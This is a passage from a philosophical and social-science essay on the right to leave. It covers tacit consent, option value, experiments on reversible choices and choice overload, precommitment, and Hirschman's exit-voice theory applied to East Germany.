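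Two objections limit the argument. The first is that an unused right does little for someone who would be ruined by using it. Sharp replies that a costly exit is still better than none, but he concedes the main point and concludes that states owe people real options, not just permission to go. The second is that emigrants only exchange one state for another. Sharp compares them to workers, who may have to work for somebody but are still better off if they can leave a particular boss. States also differ, and even someone who can't avoid being ruled can try to avoid the worst rulers. This reply depends on those differences, because if all states were much the same, citizens could escape a particular government but would be subject to the same kind of power wherever they went.

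Like Green, Sharp doesn't think an open border excuses how a government treats the people who stay, since they also have a right to live as equals at home.

### Does staying show consent?

In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws of Athens argue that Socrates agreed to obey them by staying in the city when he was free to leave. They add that he was not forced, deceived or hurried into agreeing, and these are sensible conditions for any agreement. If staying counted as consent because people could leave, an unused right to exit would be very valuable to governments, since everyone who stayed would have authorised their power.

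David Hume attacked this kind of reasoning in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), and he too used the example of a man carried off in his sleep, this time onto a ship. Hume argued that it is absurd to say the man consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, because if he leaves he "must leap into the ocean, and perish". Hume thought a poor peasant was in much the same position, because he speaks no foreign language, knows no foreign customs and lives from day to day on small wages.

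Suppose Hume's passenger turns out to love the sea. He now stays aboard as willingly as Locke's visitor stays in the locked room, but he still hasn't agreed that the captain may flog him, because liking a place is different from accepting someone's authority over it. This is awkward for Locke's theory of tacit consent, since his own example shows that a person can stay somewhere willingly without being able to leave.

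Governments could answer Hume by making it cheaper to emigrate. Sharp doubts that this would be enough. People consent only if they clearly face a choice and know what they are agreeing to, and few residents have any idea that they might be authorising the state when they renew a lease. Leaving one's country also brings hardships that no subsidy can remove, and people have a right to remain where they are, so they shouldn't have to move abroad to withhold their consent.

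Michael Otsuka's *Libertarianism without Inequality* describes a world without any of these obstacles, in a thought experiment that Bertram (2004) discusses in *Libertarianism without inequality (6)*. People live on an enormous archipelago with more good islands than anyone needs. Travel is fast and cheap, and anybody who dislikes every existing society can settle an island alone. Some people found a copy of the court at Versailles and hold a fair lottery to decide who will be a duke and who a peasant. Others set up a state under strict religious law. Otsuka argued that such regimes would be legitimate, however illiberal, because their subjects freely accepted them. Parents would have a duty to preserve their children's ability to choose and leave.

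Otsuka's archipelago must meet much stricter conditions than Kukathas's. In replies to readers under Bertram's post, he said that people who leave would receive full compensation for every expense and loss, including lost social ties. His argument doesn't support any existing theocracy, and he didn't intend it to, because no actual state offers close to that much compensation.

Bertram objected that even a free choice shouldn't bind a person for life. We have bankruptcy laws for people who borrowed foolishly and divorce laws for people who married badly. On Otsuka's view, a man who helped found a theocracy in his youth and later lost his faith could rightly be punished for apostasy. Otsuka answered that liberals let adults smoke and ride motorcycles, which can also do them lasting harm. He saw divorce laws as protection against exploitation where wealth and power are unequal. Among equals,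 he argued, adults should be able to make a marriage that can't end, although a permanent commitment would need a higher standard of consent than most eighteen-year-olds could meet. Bertram replied that even the richest and least vulnerable people misjudge their own feelings.

Wall distinguishes living autonomously, by directing one's life as it goes along, from autonomously choosing, once, a life that somebody else will direct. Otsuka's founder has made that single choice. Suppose the theocracy's harbour is open. The man who lost his faith can then sail away with full compensation, and Bertram's objection loses most of its force. But if, at twenty, he signed away his right to leave, the objection is as strong as ever. He is protected by being able to leave at forty, not by what he signed. The strongest form of the consent argument therefore depends on an exit that stays open, and in the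 world as it is, staying is poor evidence of consent.

### Putting a value on an unused option

Economists have usually valued a set of options at the value of its best member. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010) illustrates this with Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. By the usual method, she is equally well off whether she chooses engineering from a wide range of careers or has no other choice, because the careers she doesn't take add no value.

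David Kreps showed in 1979 how unused options could be worth something even to a person who cares only about results. In his model, people first pick a menu and later pick an item from it, when their tastes may have changed. Suppose Locke's visitor knows about the lock in advance and must decide in the afternoon which of the two rooms to visit. Staying will be worth 10 to him if the evening goes well and 2 if it doesn't, with an even chance of each. Going home early is worth 4 either way.

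- In the locked room he must stay, so he can expect an average of 10 and 2, which is 6.
- In the unlocked room he will stay if the evening goes well and leave if it doesn't, so he can expect an average of 10 and 4, which is 7.

The working door is worth 1 to him that afternoon. He is right to want it even if the evening goes well and he never uses it.

Kreps proved a general result about people who think like this. He assumed that a person can rank all menus consistently and that she never likes a menu less because it has more on it. He also assumed that if some extra items add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing once the menu has grown in other ways. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if the value of a menu A were

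V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s)

where s runs over her possible future states of mind, x is an item on the menu, and U(x, s) is what that item would be worth to her in that state. For each state she takes the best item the menu would offer her, and then she adds up the results. (In the example, U already includes the one-half chances.) Economists call the extra worth of keeping a choice open its option value. It comes entirely from uncertainty. If the visitor were certain that he would enjoy the evening, both rooms would be worth 10 and he should pay nothing for a working door.

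Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu tried in 1990 to capture something that Kreps had left out, the value of freedom apart from anything it brings. They looked for a way to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer, and they proposed three rules, or axioms:

- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
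- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change which set offers more.

Each rule looks harmless, but together they allow only one ranking, which is by the number of options. By the first rule, {a} ties with {b}. If we add c to both, {a, c} ties with {b, c} by the third rule. Swapping one option for another therefore makes no difference, and repeated swaps show that all sets of the same size tie. By the second rule, {a, b} beats {a}. If we add c to both, {a, b, c} beats {a, c}, so a set with one more option always offers more freedom.

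Counting goes wrong when some of the options are almost the same. Suppose a young man who grew up in a religious farming colony can stay there or move to either of two other colonies with the same rules, work and clothes. His cousin can choose between the home colony and a job in the city. By counting, the young man is freer, because he has three options and his cousin has two, although he can live only one kind of life. This is partly due to the third rule. Being able to live in the home colony adds a great deal to a set that contains only the city, and almost nothing to a set that contains only an identical colony, but under the rule we can't take account of what is already in the set.

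Foster weakened the rules one at a time to see which was most responsible for the result. If an extra option doesn't have to increase freedom but can never reduce it, the only alternative to counting is to rank all sets as equal. If, in addition, the third rule covers only adding options and not removing them, one can count up to some ceiling, after which further options add nothing. That at least resembles Raz's idea of having enough. But in every version, sets of the same size still tie because the first rule treats all single options alike. Foster attributes the result mainly to that rule. He also notes that a method like Kreps's can lead to counting if we treat every possible preference as equally likely. Counting therefore makes some sense if we know nothing about what people want, but we usually know a good deal.

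Hardly anyone now defends measuring freedom by simply counting options. Shnayderman (2016), in *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, reports that people on both sides of the debate over measurement agree that a more varied set of options offers more freedom, other things being equal. They disagree about whether we can say how varied a set is without deciding which differences matter. Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, suggests that part of the dispute comes from confusing freedom with freedom of choice, and that separating the two may help settle whether similarity between options is relevant.

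Carter wants to measure freedom without judging how good the options are. He argues that if freedom is valuable as such, then it must matter how much of it a person has, apart from what each option is worth to her. Similarly, it is worth having more money even before one has any purchase in mind. On Carter's view, the man in the locked room has lost something real because he can't do any of the countless things that people do outside, even though he doesn't want to do them.

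### The case against counting unused options at all

Many philosophers think that options matter only for what they let us do or become. Charles Taylor made the point in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979) by comparing Britain with communist Albania. Albania had banned religion, but it also had far fewer traffic lights. Londoners had to stop at lights every day, while even devout people might worship in public only once a week, so if we counted the acts that each country prevented, Albania could seem freer. Taylor thought this absurd, because religion is central to people's lives and waiting at traffic lights isn't. On his view, the freedom to leave a faith or a marriage is important because of what faith and marriage mean to people, not because of how many options it gives them.

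Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) that extra options can make people worse off. Choosing takes time and effort, and people become responsible for things that used to simply happen to them. In his example, once prenatal testing can show whether a fetus has a disability, other people may blame parents for the child they have. Exit rights can have the same effect. When nobody could divorce, people saw a woman with a cruel husband as unlucky, but now that she can, they ask her why she doesn't leave. Dworkin still valued choice, but thought its deeper value lay in being recognised as someone capable of choosing.

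Wall adds that some options defeat our own plans. Ulysses was better off tied to the mast than free to swim to the Sirens. People who marry or make promises also close off options deliberately, and doing so may be part of running their own lives. Experiments can test whether people like having more choices and whether it does them any good.

Gianfranco Pellegrino argues against Carter that some actions are valuable only if people perform them freely, but that freedom adds no further value of its own. Sen's example of fasting fits this account quite well. The fast has value only if the person could have eaten, but that ability need not count as an extra benefit.

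Carter replies to critics like Taylor that it matters both how much freedom people have and what their particular freedoms are worth. The Albanian comparison shows only that quantity isn't everything. This is fair, although it is hard to feel the loss of an option like a fourth identical colony. I think Sharp's marriages make a better reply. The two wives do the same things, and we can suppose that they are equally content and will never want to leave. If options matter only for what people do with them, the marriages ought to be equally good, and they don't seem to be. A defender of the opposing view could say that one wife gets to be more nearly her husband's equal than the other does. That seems true, but the defender would then be conceding that an exit she never uses has made her life better.

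These accounts differ over how much a contented person should give up to keep the ability to leave. Kreps treats exit as insurance for her welfare, so the amount depends on how likely she is to change her mind, and if she has no doubts she should give up nothing. On Raz's view, she should give something up if her life is too narrow for her to be autonomous, and otherwise has little reason to. For Sen and Costella, being able to leave gives meaning to her staying, so one real alternative may be enough and a tenth adds little. Pettit and Sharp value protection from power, so they would have her give something up when another person controls whether she can leave, but not to remove an obstacle that nobody controls. Only Carter would have her give up something in every case, because he considers freedom good in itself, but leaving is then just one of the many things she is free to do. Sharp's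 argument best explains why being able to leave is different from having another option, but it applies only where somebody has power over the person who stays.

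## Do people want open options, and are they better off with them?

Economists and psychologists have tried to measure how much people give up to keep their options open, and whether they are glad of it afterwards. In experiments, people often pay to keep an option, but there is some evidence that they like their choice less while they can still change it. These experiments mostly involve small stakes, such as a few cents, a poster or a jar of jam.

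### Paying to decide for oneself

A person who refuses to hand over a decision may think she will decide better than anyone else. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports a two-part experiment in Zurich that tested whether people also value deciding for its own sake. In the first part, each participant had a partner. One of the two had to choose a project and how much effort to put into it, and the result affected what both of them earned. More effort raised the odds of success but cost money. The participant could make these decisions herself or leave them to her partner, and she had to state the minimum effort her partner would have to make for her to give up control. She should have been indifferent between keeping control and giving it up at exactly that level of effort.

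Each of those possibilities amounts to a lottery with known odds and prizes. In the second part, participants put a cash value on the same lotteries, now with no decision attached. Someone who cared only about the money would have valued the lottery from keeping control and the lottery from giving it up equally. On average, participants valued the lottery from giving up control about 17 per cent more highly. So in the first part they had demanded a better lottery in return for giving up control than the money alone could justify, and the difference is roughly what they were willing to pay to decide for themselves.

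Ferreira (2024), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, used experiments in France and Japan to test why people value control over decisions. They might want independence from others, enjoy power, or like to rely on themselves. Participants in both countries put a significant value on control, but only self-reliance explained a significant part of it. This result fits slightly poorly with Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which independence from other people's power should matter most. But Pettit was arguing about what people are owed, and a stranger who makes one decision in a laboratory has far less power over someone than a husband or a landlord can have.

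### Doors that vanish

People also give up money to keep options they have little use for. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, recruited 157 people to play a computer game with three doors. Each door led to a room where every click earned a small random sum, averaging three cents in all three rooms. Players had 100 clicks, and moving to another room used one up. For some players, the doors stayed as they were. For the others, a door shrank while they ignored it and vanished for good after 15 clicks unless they clicked on it to restore it.

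Players with vanishing doors changed rooms 16.7 times on average, and the other players changed 7.5 times. The most profitable plan was to choose any room and stay there. Players with vanishing doors earned 14 per cent less than they would have that way, and the others earned 8 per cent less. But nobody had told them that the rooms paid the same, so some of the switching was sensible exploration.

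Shin and Ariely therefore ran the game again with 105 people, telling some of them that the averages were identical and giving others a practice round. The threat of losing a door had much the same effect in every group. People whose doors were safe stopped visiting their least favourite room after about 10 of their 50 clicks, while people whose doors could vanish kept going back until about the 27th. In a third experiment, an extra charge of three cents per move didn't stop players from going back either.

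In the fourth experiment, with 91 people, some players could bring back a vanished door whenever they liked, so they lost nothing by letting it disappear. They still changed rooms 10.4 times on average, against 6.1 for players whose doors were permanent. Economists' option value can't explain this, because these players could always get a door back. Shin and Ariely concluded that people mainly dislike watching an option disappear. The groups were small, but if Shin and Ariely are right, distress at losing an option is poor evidence that it was worth keeping. People who sign a petition to save a branch line they never travel on may be protecting their neighbours' way to work, or they may just dislike seeing it close.

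### Liking what one can't give back

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested whether people are happier with choices they can reverse. They taught Harvard students to take and develop photographs, and each student printed two pictures that meant something to them. The students then had to give one print away. Some could swap it for the other during the next few days, and for the rest the choice was final. A few days later, students' liking for the print they kept, relative to the one they gave up, had grown more among those who couldn't swap than among those who could. The difference remained about a week later, after the chance to swap had ended. A separate group, asked to predict their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

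Sixty-four students took part, but about half only made predictions and Gilbert and Ebert had to drop several others, so the result about liking comes from 25 people. These students knew before choosing whether they could change their minds, so those with a final choice may have chosen more carefully.

A second experiment, with 60 students, removed that problem. Each student ranked nine art posters, chose between their third and fourth favourites, and learned only afterwards whether they could exchange their choice. Students who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it higher 15 minutes later, but the others did not. Gilbert and Ebert then described the study to 89 more students and asked which version they would rather join. Two-thirds preferred the one that allowed exchanges.

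Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people are good at making the best of things, but only start once they stop looking for a way out. In their example, a man who can't return his small red sports car tells himself that it feels like a space capsule, while an owner with a refund period keeps noticing how cramped it is. People don't foresee how well they will do this, which fits a wider pattern in the research on predicted feelings reviewed in Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022). People usually know whether an event will make them feel good or bad, but overestimate how strongly they will feel it.

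Later work has mostly supported the idea. In the first of two experiments in *Keeping one's options open* (2011), a decision stayed more active in people's minds while they could still change it. In the Leiden Psychology Blog post *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?*, a psychologist who has run several such studies explains that being able to reverse a choice makes people dwell on the things that reduce their satisfaction with it. The researcher Geir Kirkebøen also suggests, in an article by Science Norway, that people who do change their minds regret what they gave up more than they enjoy what they gained, even when things turn out well.

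*Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility: An Empirical Overview* (2016), a review by Lottie Bullens and Frenk van Harreveld, overstates the strength of the earlier findings when it calls them unequivocal. The original experiments were small, much of the follow-up work comes from Bullens and van Harreveld's own group in Amsterdam, and direct replications of the photography study by anyone else are hard to find.

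The claim that people like final choices better is plausible but not well established, and related research also gives some reason for caution. Psychologists have long believed that people who agree to argue for something they don't believe will change their opinions to match. *When replication fails what to conclude and not to conclude* (Sleegers, 2024) discusses the failure of the largest multi-laboratory attempt to reproduce the classic experiment on this effect. That attempt did not test reversible choices, but both theories rely on people adjusting their attitudes to fit what they have done.

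### Too many jams

Another complaint about choice is that people can have too many options at once. Iyengar and Lepper (2000), in *When Choice is Demotivating*, set up a tasting table in an upmarket grocery shop with either 24 jams or 6. When the table had 24 jams, 60 per cent of passing customers stopped, compared with 40 per cent when it had 6. Everyone who stopped received a coupon for a dollar off. Four of the 145 people who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 31 of the 104 who stopped at the small one.

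Iyengar and Lepper similarly found that people who chose from 30 chocolates enjoyed choosing more than people who chose from 6, but had more difficulty choosing and were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked. When the researchers offered to pay participants in money or chocolates, 12 per cent of those who had chosen from 30 took the chocolates, compared with 48 per cent of those who had chosen from 6.

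The psychologist Benjamin Scheibehenne tried to find out when the effect in the famous jam study occurs. *Is less always more?* (Jarrett, 2009) describes experiments in which Scheibehenne's team asked 598 people to choose among restaurants, charities and music downloads. The team found that too much choice was a problem only when people had to justify what they chose. In 2010 Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 published and unpublished experiments, which had about 5,000 participants in total. The average effect of offering more options was almost exactly zero, but the results varied widely between experiments.

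An average effect of zero can mean that extra options have no effect, or that they help some people and hurt others. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman argued for the second reading in a 2015 meta-analysis of 99 results. In their analysis, large assortments cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult (under time pressure, say), when people don't know what they like, and when they are trying to decide rather than just browse. The general claim that more choice makes people worse off has not held up, but the narrower claim that it does so under particular conditions has more support.

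Those conditions fit someone who has just left an enclosed community fairly well. She has to choose a town, a job and a set of friends, often in a hurry, and nothing in her upbringing has taught her which she would like. She may well find forty job advertisements harder to deal with than four. This is a good reason to give her an adviser, or the kind of entrance path that Ben-Porath recommends. The experiments don't justify keeping her at home, because they compared having many options with having a few, and didn't test having none. Even the shoppers at the smaller table had six jams to choose from and could leave without buying any.

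### The case for a closed door

If people really are happier with choices they can't reverse, a life with every exit open may lack something. Shin and Ariely give the example of a student who can't decide between computer programming and poetry, so he keeps taking classes in both and becomes proficient in each but expert in neither. A craft takes years to master, and a violinist who also keeps up her training as an accountant has less time to practice, so she will probably play worse.

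Limits on leaving a marriage also matter to the other spouse. A woman who gives up her job so the family can move for her husband's career is relying on him to stay, and she would be unwise to do it if he could leave tomorrow without losing anything. A monk similarly vows to stay through the years when he won't feel like staying, and a promise to stay only while he enjoyed it would not bind him.

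In a footnote, Gilbert and Ebert mention the psychologist David Myers's suggestion that being able to leave a marriage had made people less content. Americans' satisfaction with marriage had fallen each year for 25 years, although Myers reasoned that easier divorce should have raised the average by letting the unhappiest couples leave. But much else changed in American marriages over that period, including how many wives had jobs and what couples expected of each other, so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of divorce.

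The political theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known account of why a rational person might remove her own options, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens sing, but knows that the song will make him want to steer towards them, which would wreck the ship. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Elster called this precommitment, which means changing something in the outside world now to make it more likely that you will carry out a plan later. Merely resolving to ignore the Sirens wouldn't count, because it changes nothing outside Ulysses. The rope works because he can easily let the crew tie him up before he hears the song, when resisting it later would be nearly impossible.

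Some people choose to restrict their own options. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 customers of a Philippine bank an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. The account offered nothing in return for this restriction, yet 28 per cent opened one. A year later, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among the customers who received the offer than in a control group. Because the other 72 per cent did not open an account, the experiment supports letting people restrict their own options, but not imposing restrictions on everyone.

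### Who closes it

Ulysses decides which option to give up and for how long, and his crew untie him once the ship is past the island. If they had tied him up for their own reasons, he would have been just as constrained, but we would call it a mutiny. Elster later warned, in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), against treating every constitution as a society binding itself, because the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others. Similarly, the founders of a religious colony who swore never to leave may have bound themselves, but their grandchildren were born into the colony without making that choice.

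Contentment can't justify this distinction, though. In the poster experiment, the experimenter made the choice final, and the students still liked their posters better. If people adapt to losing options no matter who removes them, a community that stops its members from leaving may make some of them more satisfied with it. The objection to removing other people's options therefore has to be about who has the right to decide and what happens to those for whom staying is terrible.

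We can't use the photography experiment to judge how exit rights affect people who badly need to leave. One student who was allowed to swap her print asked to do so, and Gilbert and Ebert left her out of the analysis. That was reasonable because they wanted to know how people feel about the print they keep, but an exit right matters most to people like her. Suppose that banning divorce made 90 contented spouses one point happier on a ten-point scale and 10 desperate ones six points less happy. Average happiness would rise by 0.3 points, even though ten people would be trapped in marriages they couldn't bear.

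The stakes also matter. A student's fourth-favourite poster is hardly worse than her third, so she risks almost nothing by being stuck with it. Gilbert and Ebert acknowledge that being able to change their minds may well make people more satisfied when they must choose a home, job or spouse they know little about.

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) invited people who couldn't make up their minds to let a coin toss decide. Among those facing important decisions, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, people whose coin toss came up for change were more likely to make the change, and six months later they reported being happier than people whose toss came up for carrying on as before. This suggests that people who are torn about leaving tend to stay too long. It doesn't show that most people should leave, because Levitt's volunteers were unusually undecided and he relied largely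 on what they told him.

People who value commitment have created forms of it that take time to enter and still allow people to leave. Under Catholic canon law, someone joining a religious order must spend at least a year as a novice and then at least three years under temporary vows before taking permanent ones. Even after that, a monk or nun with grave reasons can ask the Church for release. Since 1997, couples in Louisiana have been able to choose a "covenant marriage", which requires counselling beforehand and is harder to end. Few couples have chosen one, and those who do can still divorce after adultery, abuse or two years apart.

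## Does the possibility of leaving restrain those in power?

A husband who knows that his wife could divorce him has a reason to treat her better. Many defenders of exit rights expect something similar of churches, employers and governments. They argue that if members can leave, leaders will have to behave well enough to keep them, which also benefits members who don't want to leave. But a leader who loses nothing when people go has no such reason to behave well, and if his critics leave first, he may find it easier to lead without them.

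### Who leaves first

Albert Hirschman worked out the basic mechanism in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, mostly with firms in mind. Suppose a bakery's bread gets worse and some customers start buying elsewhere. The baker's takings fall, so he can see that something is wrong and has a reason to fix it. He can't tell from his takings what the problem is, but a customer who complains can tell him that the crust is burnt. Hirschman thought firms recover best when they have both alert and inert customers. The alert ones warn the baker by leaving, and the inert ones still buy enough to keep him in business while he fixes the problem.

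The possibility of leaving restrains those in power only if departures harm them. Hirschman pointed out that firms selling equally bad products may exchange dissatisfied customers. A carmaker, for example, may lose buyers to its rivals but gain about as many from them, so its sales don't fall. Even a net loss of customers may not push a public body to improve. Hirschman got the idea for his book from the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly even as lorries took much of their freight. The government covered the losses, and the shippers who would have complained most effectively had already switched to lorries.

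Schools have the same problem. When a state school declines, the first parents to move their children to private schools tend to be those who care most about quality and can afford the fees. Those same parents would have noticed what was going wrong and complained to the head teacher. Hirschman concluded that a strict monopoly can sometimes produce a better school, because demanding parents then have to stay and press for improvement. The school may well improve, but a child who spends five years there in the meantime gets a worse education.

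Rulers can deliberately reduce protest by making it easier for critics to leave. Hirschman noted that Latin American governments had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and that the region's generous asylum practice could almost be called a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". He therefore expected less protest wherever it was easier to leave.

This idea has been influential, but it is hard to test. In *Exit, voice and loyalty* (2000), Keith Dowding and three co-authors reviewed thirty years of research and found the results "somewhat disappointing". They thought Hirschman's scheme was more complex than it looked, and that researchers had to separate different kinds of exit, voice and loyalty before they could test how the three affect one another.

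### When a protest works

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned Hirschman's scheme into a game between a citizen and a state. Hirschman had mostly imagined organisations that get worse by accident and would like to know about it. In the game, the state has deliberately harmed the citizen by taking something worth 1 to each of them, such as a tax, a piece of land or a civil right.

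The citizen can leave, submit or protest. Leaving gives her a life worth E, measured against a value of 0 for staying and putting up with the loss. Protesting costs her c, which may be an afternoon of her time or several years in prison. The state values her staying at L, because she works, invests or lends it political support. If she protests, the state can give back what it took or ignore her, and if it ignores her she can still leave or submit. The payoffs are:

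| What happens | Citizen gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She submits at once | 0 | 1 + L |
| She protests and the state gives in | 1 − c | L |
| She protests, the state ignores her, and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She protests, the state ignores her, and she submits | −c | 1 + L |

To solve the game, we start with the last decision and work backwards. Let c = 0.2, E = 0.3 and L = 2.

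1. Suppose the state has ignored her protest. She has already paid the 0.2, so she compares leaving, which gives her 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, with submitting, which gives her −0.2. She leaves. In general, she leaves at this point only if E is above 0.
2. The state can foresee this. If it ignores her, it keeps what it took but loses her, and gets 1. If it gives in, it keeps her and gets 2. It gives in. In general, a state facing someone who would leave gives in only if L is above 1.
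3. The citizen can foresee that too. Protesting will give her 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, leaving at once would give her 0.3, and submitting would give her 0. She protests, and gets back what she lost.

Now suppose L is only 0.5. She would still leave if the state ignored her, but the state now gets 0.5 by giving in and 1 by letting her go, so it ignores her. Protesting and then leaving would give her 0.1, while leaving straight away gives her 0.3, so she leaves without protesting. She has the same right to leave as before, and the same place to go, but the state keeps what it took.

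Both conditions are necessary. If L is 2 again and E is −0.1, she would be slightly worse off abroad than at home. After a failed protest she would stay, since −0.2 is better than −0.3. The state would then get 3 by ignoring her and 2 by giving in. It can ignore her however much it needs her, because she won't leave, so she submits.

The ability to leave therefore protects people only if those in power need them. A state that could automate most of its citizens' work would lose less if they left, so their right to leave would protect them less.

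People who are needed and able to leave don't always protest. If E were 0.9 in the example, the citizen would leave at once because 0.9 is more than 0.8, even though a protest would have succeeded. Hirschman's school example shows the same problem. The parents with the best alternatives could force the head teacher to act, but they can get nearly everything they want by paying for a private school instead.

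Clark and colleagues then let the state decide at the start whether to take anything. With L = 2 and E = 0.3, it gets 2 if it leaves the citizen alone. If it takes the benefit, she will protest and it will have to give the benefit back, leaving it with 2 minus whatever trouble the protest causes, so it is better off taking nothing. Citizens with this much power never have to use it, so their power is difficult to observe. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family reported in the late 1990s to control 40 per cent of the country's stock market, whose motto means "to be, not to be seen".

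People who never protest may be satisfied, or they may know that protesting is useless because they can't leave. A government that hears no complaints may depend heavily on its people and still be able to ignore them.

### People who can't leave themselves

The game has only one citizen, so it doesn't show whether people who can leave protect people who can't. A simple extension suggests that they sometimes do. Suppose there are 100 citizens, each one who stays is worth 2 to the state, and the state must either take 1 from everybody or take nothing. If it takes nothing, everybody stays and it gets 200. If it takes from everybody and 30 people leave, it gets 100 plus 140 for the 70 who stay, a total of 240, so it takes. If 60 people would leave, it would get only 100 + 80 = 180, so it takes nothing, and the 40 people who can't leave are protected too.

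If the state can treat people differently, though, it will take from those 40 and leave the other 60 alone, which gives it 240. Mobile people therefore protect their neighbours only if enough of them would leave and the same rules apply to everyone. A government might drop a flat increase in income tax because it might drive out the engineers, but it could then tax small farmers, who can't take their land with them.

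Clark and colleagues go further and argue that protest has no power without a credible exit. This is partly because they define exit as any withdrawal of loyalty, including voting for another party, working less or moving one's savings. If exit means physically leaving, protest can succeed without it, since voters remove governments without leaving the country.

Their analysis also assumes that people can already organise a protest, which may be easiest when nobody can leave. The political scientist Luis Medina imagines a dictator wondering whether he can safely multiply the price of water by five. Everyone needs water, so nobody can escape the increase alone, and each person knows that the others are equally desperate. A small protest could quickly grow. Protest also shows the dictator how much people will put up with, which he doesn't know in advance. He might double the price first, see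 the crowds gather and back down long before they could overthrow him.

If so, making it easier to leave may not always lead to better treatment. People who can leave easily may get concessions by threatening to go, and people who can't leave at all may get them by organising. Those in between are in a weaker position. For example, a parent who could just about afford a private school by giving up holidays may not be ready to leave, but may also think it isn't worth spending her evenings organising a campaign.

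### East Germany

The best-known case is East Germany, which steadily lost people until it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Clark and colleagues argue that the regime had realised how much it depended on its citizens and took away their leverage by shutting them in. For decades afterwards, most observers thought the regime was stable because few people openly opposed it. In May 1989 Hungary began to dismantle its border fence with Austria, and by September it was letting East Germans through to the West.

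People in Leipzig then demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September. According to the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November. The Wall opened three days later, and within a year East Germany had ceased to exist.

Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, accepted that exit and voice had worked together to bring down the regime. His seesaw theory had implied that the open border would weaken the protests, because the angriest people could now leave. Some demonstrators chanted "We want out", and others chanted "We're staying here". Activists he interviewed in Leipzig in 1992 said the second chant had also meant something like "you won't get rid of us", which told the government that it would have to deal with people at home who could have left.

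Departures can encourage protest by showing people how many others are unhappy. Under a dictatorship, a man who hates the government may think he is almost alone, because nobody criticizes it in public, until three colleagues fail to return from their holidays in Hungary. *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006) treats this kind of interaction between exit and collective protest as central to the East German revolution. But protest also depends on friends and colleagues who trust each other, so departures can weaken it by taking some of them away.

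Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim tested both effects in 2003 by comparing emigration and protest across East German districts. They found that protest increased with emigration up to a point and then declined. Hirschman's original theory therefore seems to describe the districts that lost the most people, and his revised account seems to describe the rest.

This is good evidence that exit can help protest, but exit was only one of several causes. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, found that people protested earlier in counties where the regime had imprisoned more of its opponents. This effect goes back to the mid-1980s, before anyone could leave through Hungary. The Berlin School of Economics describes research by Johannes Buggle, Max Deter and Martin Lange on how personal ties between Protestant pastors helped people share information and organise.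 The Soviet Union, which had sent in troops in 1953, also made protest much less dangerous by declining to do so again. In the game, that would lower c without changing E.

East Germans also had an unusually good place to go. West Germany was richer, shared their language and treated them as citizens as soon as they arrived, while a Polish dissident who crossed a border became a refugee. Poland's rulers could also expect their country to survive reform, whereas East Germany had little reason to exist as a separate state once its people could choose the other Germany. Exit therefore put nearly as much pressure on the East German government as a government could face.

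Before 1989 people could apply to emigrate, and the regime chose with some care whom to let go. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023) studied a random sample of the applications, from more than 20,000 pages of declassified files. Officials were more likely to approve pensioners and less likely to approve professionals. Active opponents were also more likely to get permission, but the state punished them for applying.

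The regime punished people who applied to leave because otherwise thousands of contented people would quickly have started criticising the government to get to the West. The punishment allowed it to get rid of those who were determined to go while keeping the rest quiet.

This pattern fits the game closely, and it weakens the case for relying on exit to restrain rulers. East German officials refused to let doctors leave because losing them would have hurt the state, which is also why a doctor's threat to leave should have had some force. Pensioners could leave because the state would no longer have to pay their pensions. The people a government most needs would have the most leverage if they could leave, so a government that controls the border has the strongest reason to keep them in.

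### Choosing a group with rules

East Germans were escaping an oppressive state, but people can also leave a group to avoid doing their share. If leaving were easy, contributors might support everyone else until they gave up too. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in an experiment published in *Science* in 2006.

Eighty-four participants played 30 rounds of a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into the fund. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members, whether or not they had contributed. In a group of ten, a player who put in one token got back only 0.16 of it, so each player earned most by putting in nothing. Yet everyone would earn more if they all put in everything than if no one did.

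Before each round, players chose between two groups. In one, nobody could do anything about free riders. In the other, members could see what each person had contributed and pay one token either to take three away from someone or to give someone an extra one.

Only about a third of the players chose the group with punishment in the first round. Contributions in the group without punishment soon collapsed. Players could see how both groups were doing, and they began to move. By the end, more than nine in ten had joined the group with punishment, where nearly everyone contributed almost everything. Many newcomers who had been free riding raised their contributions as soon as they arrived.

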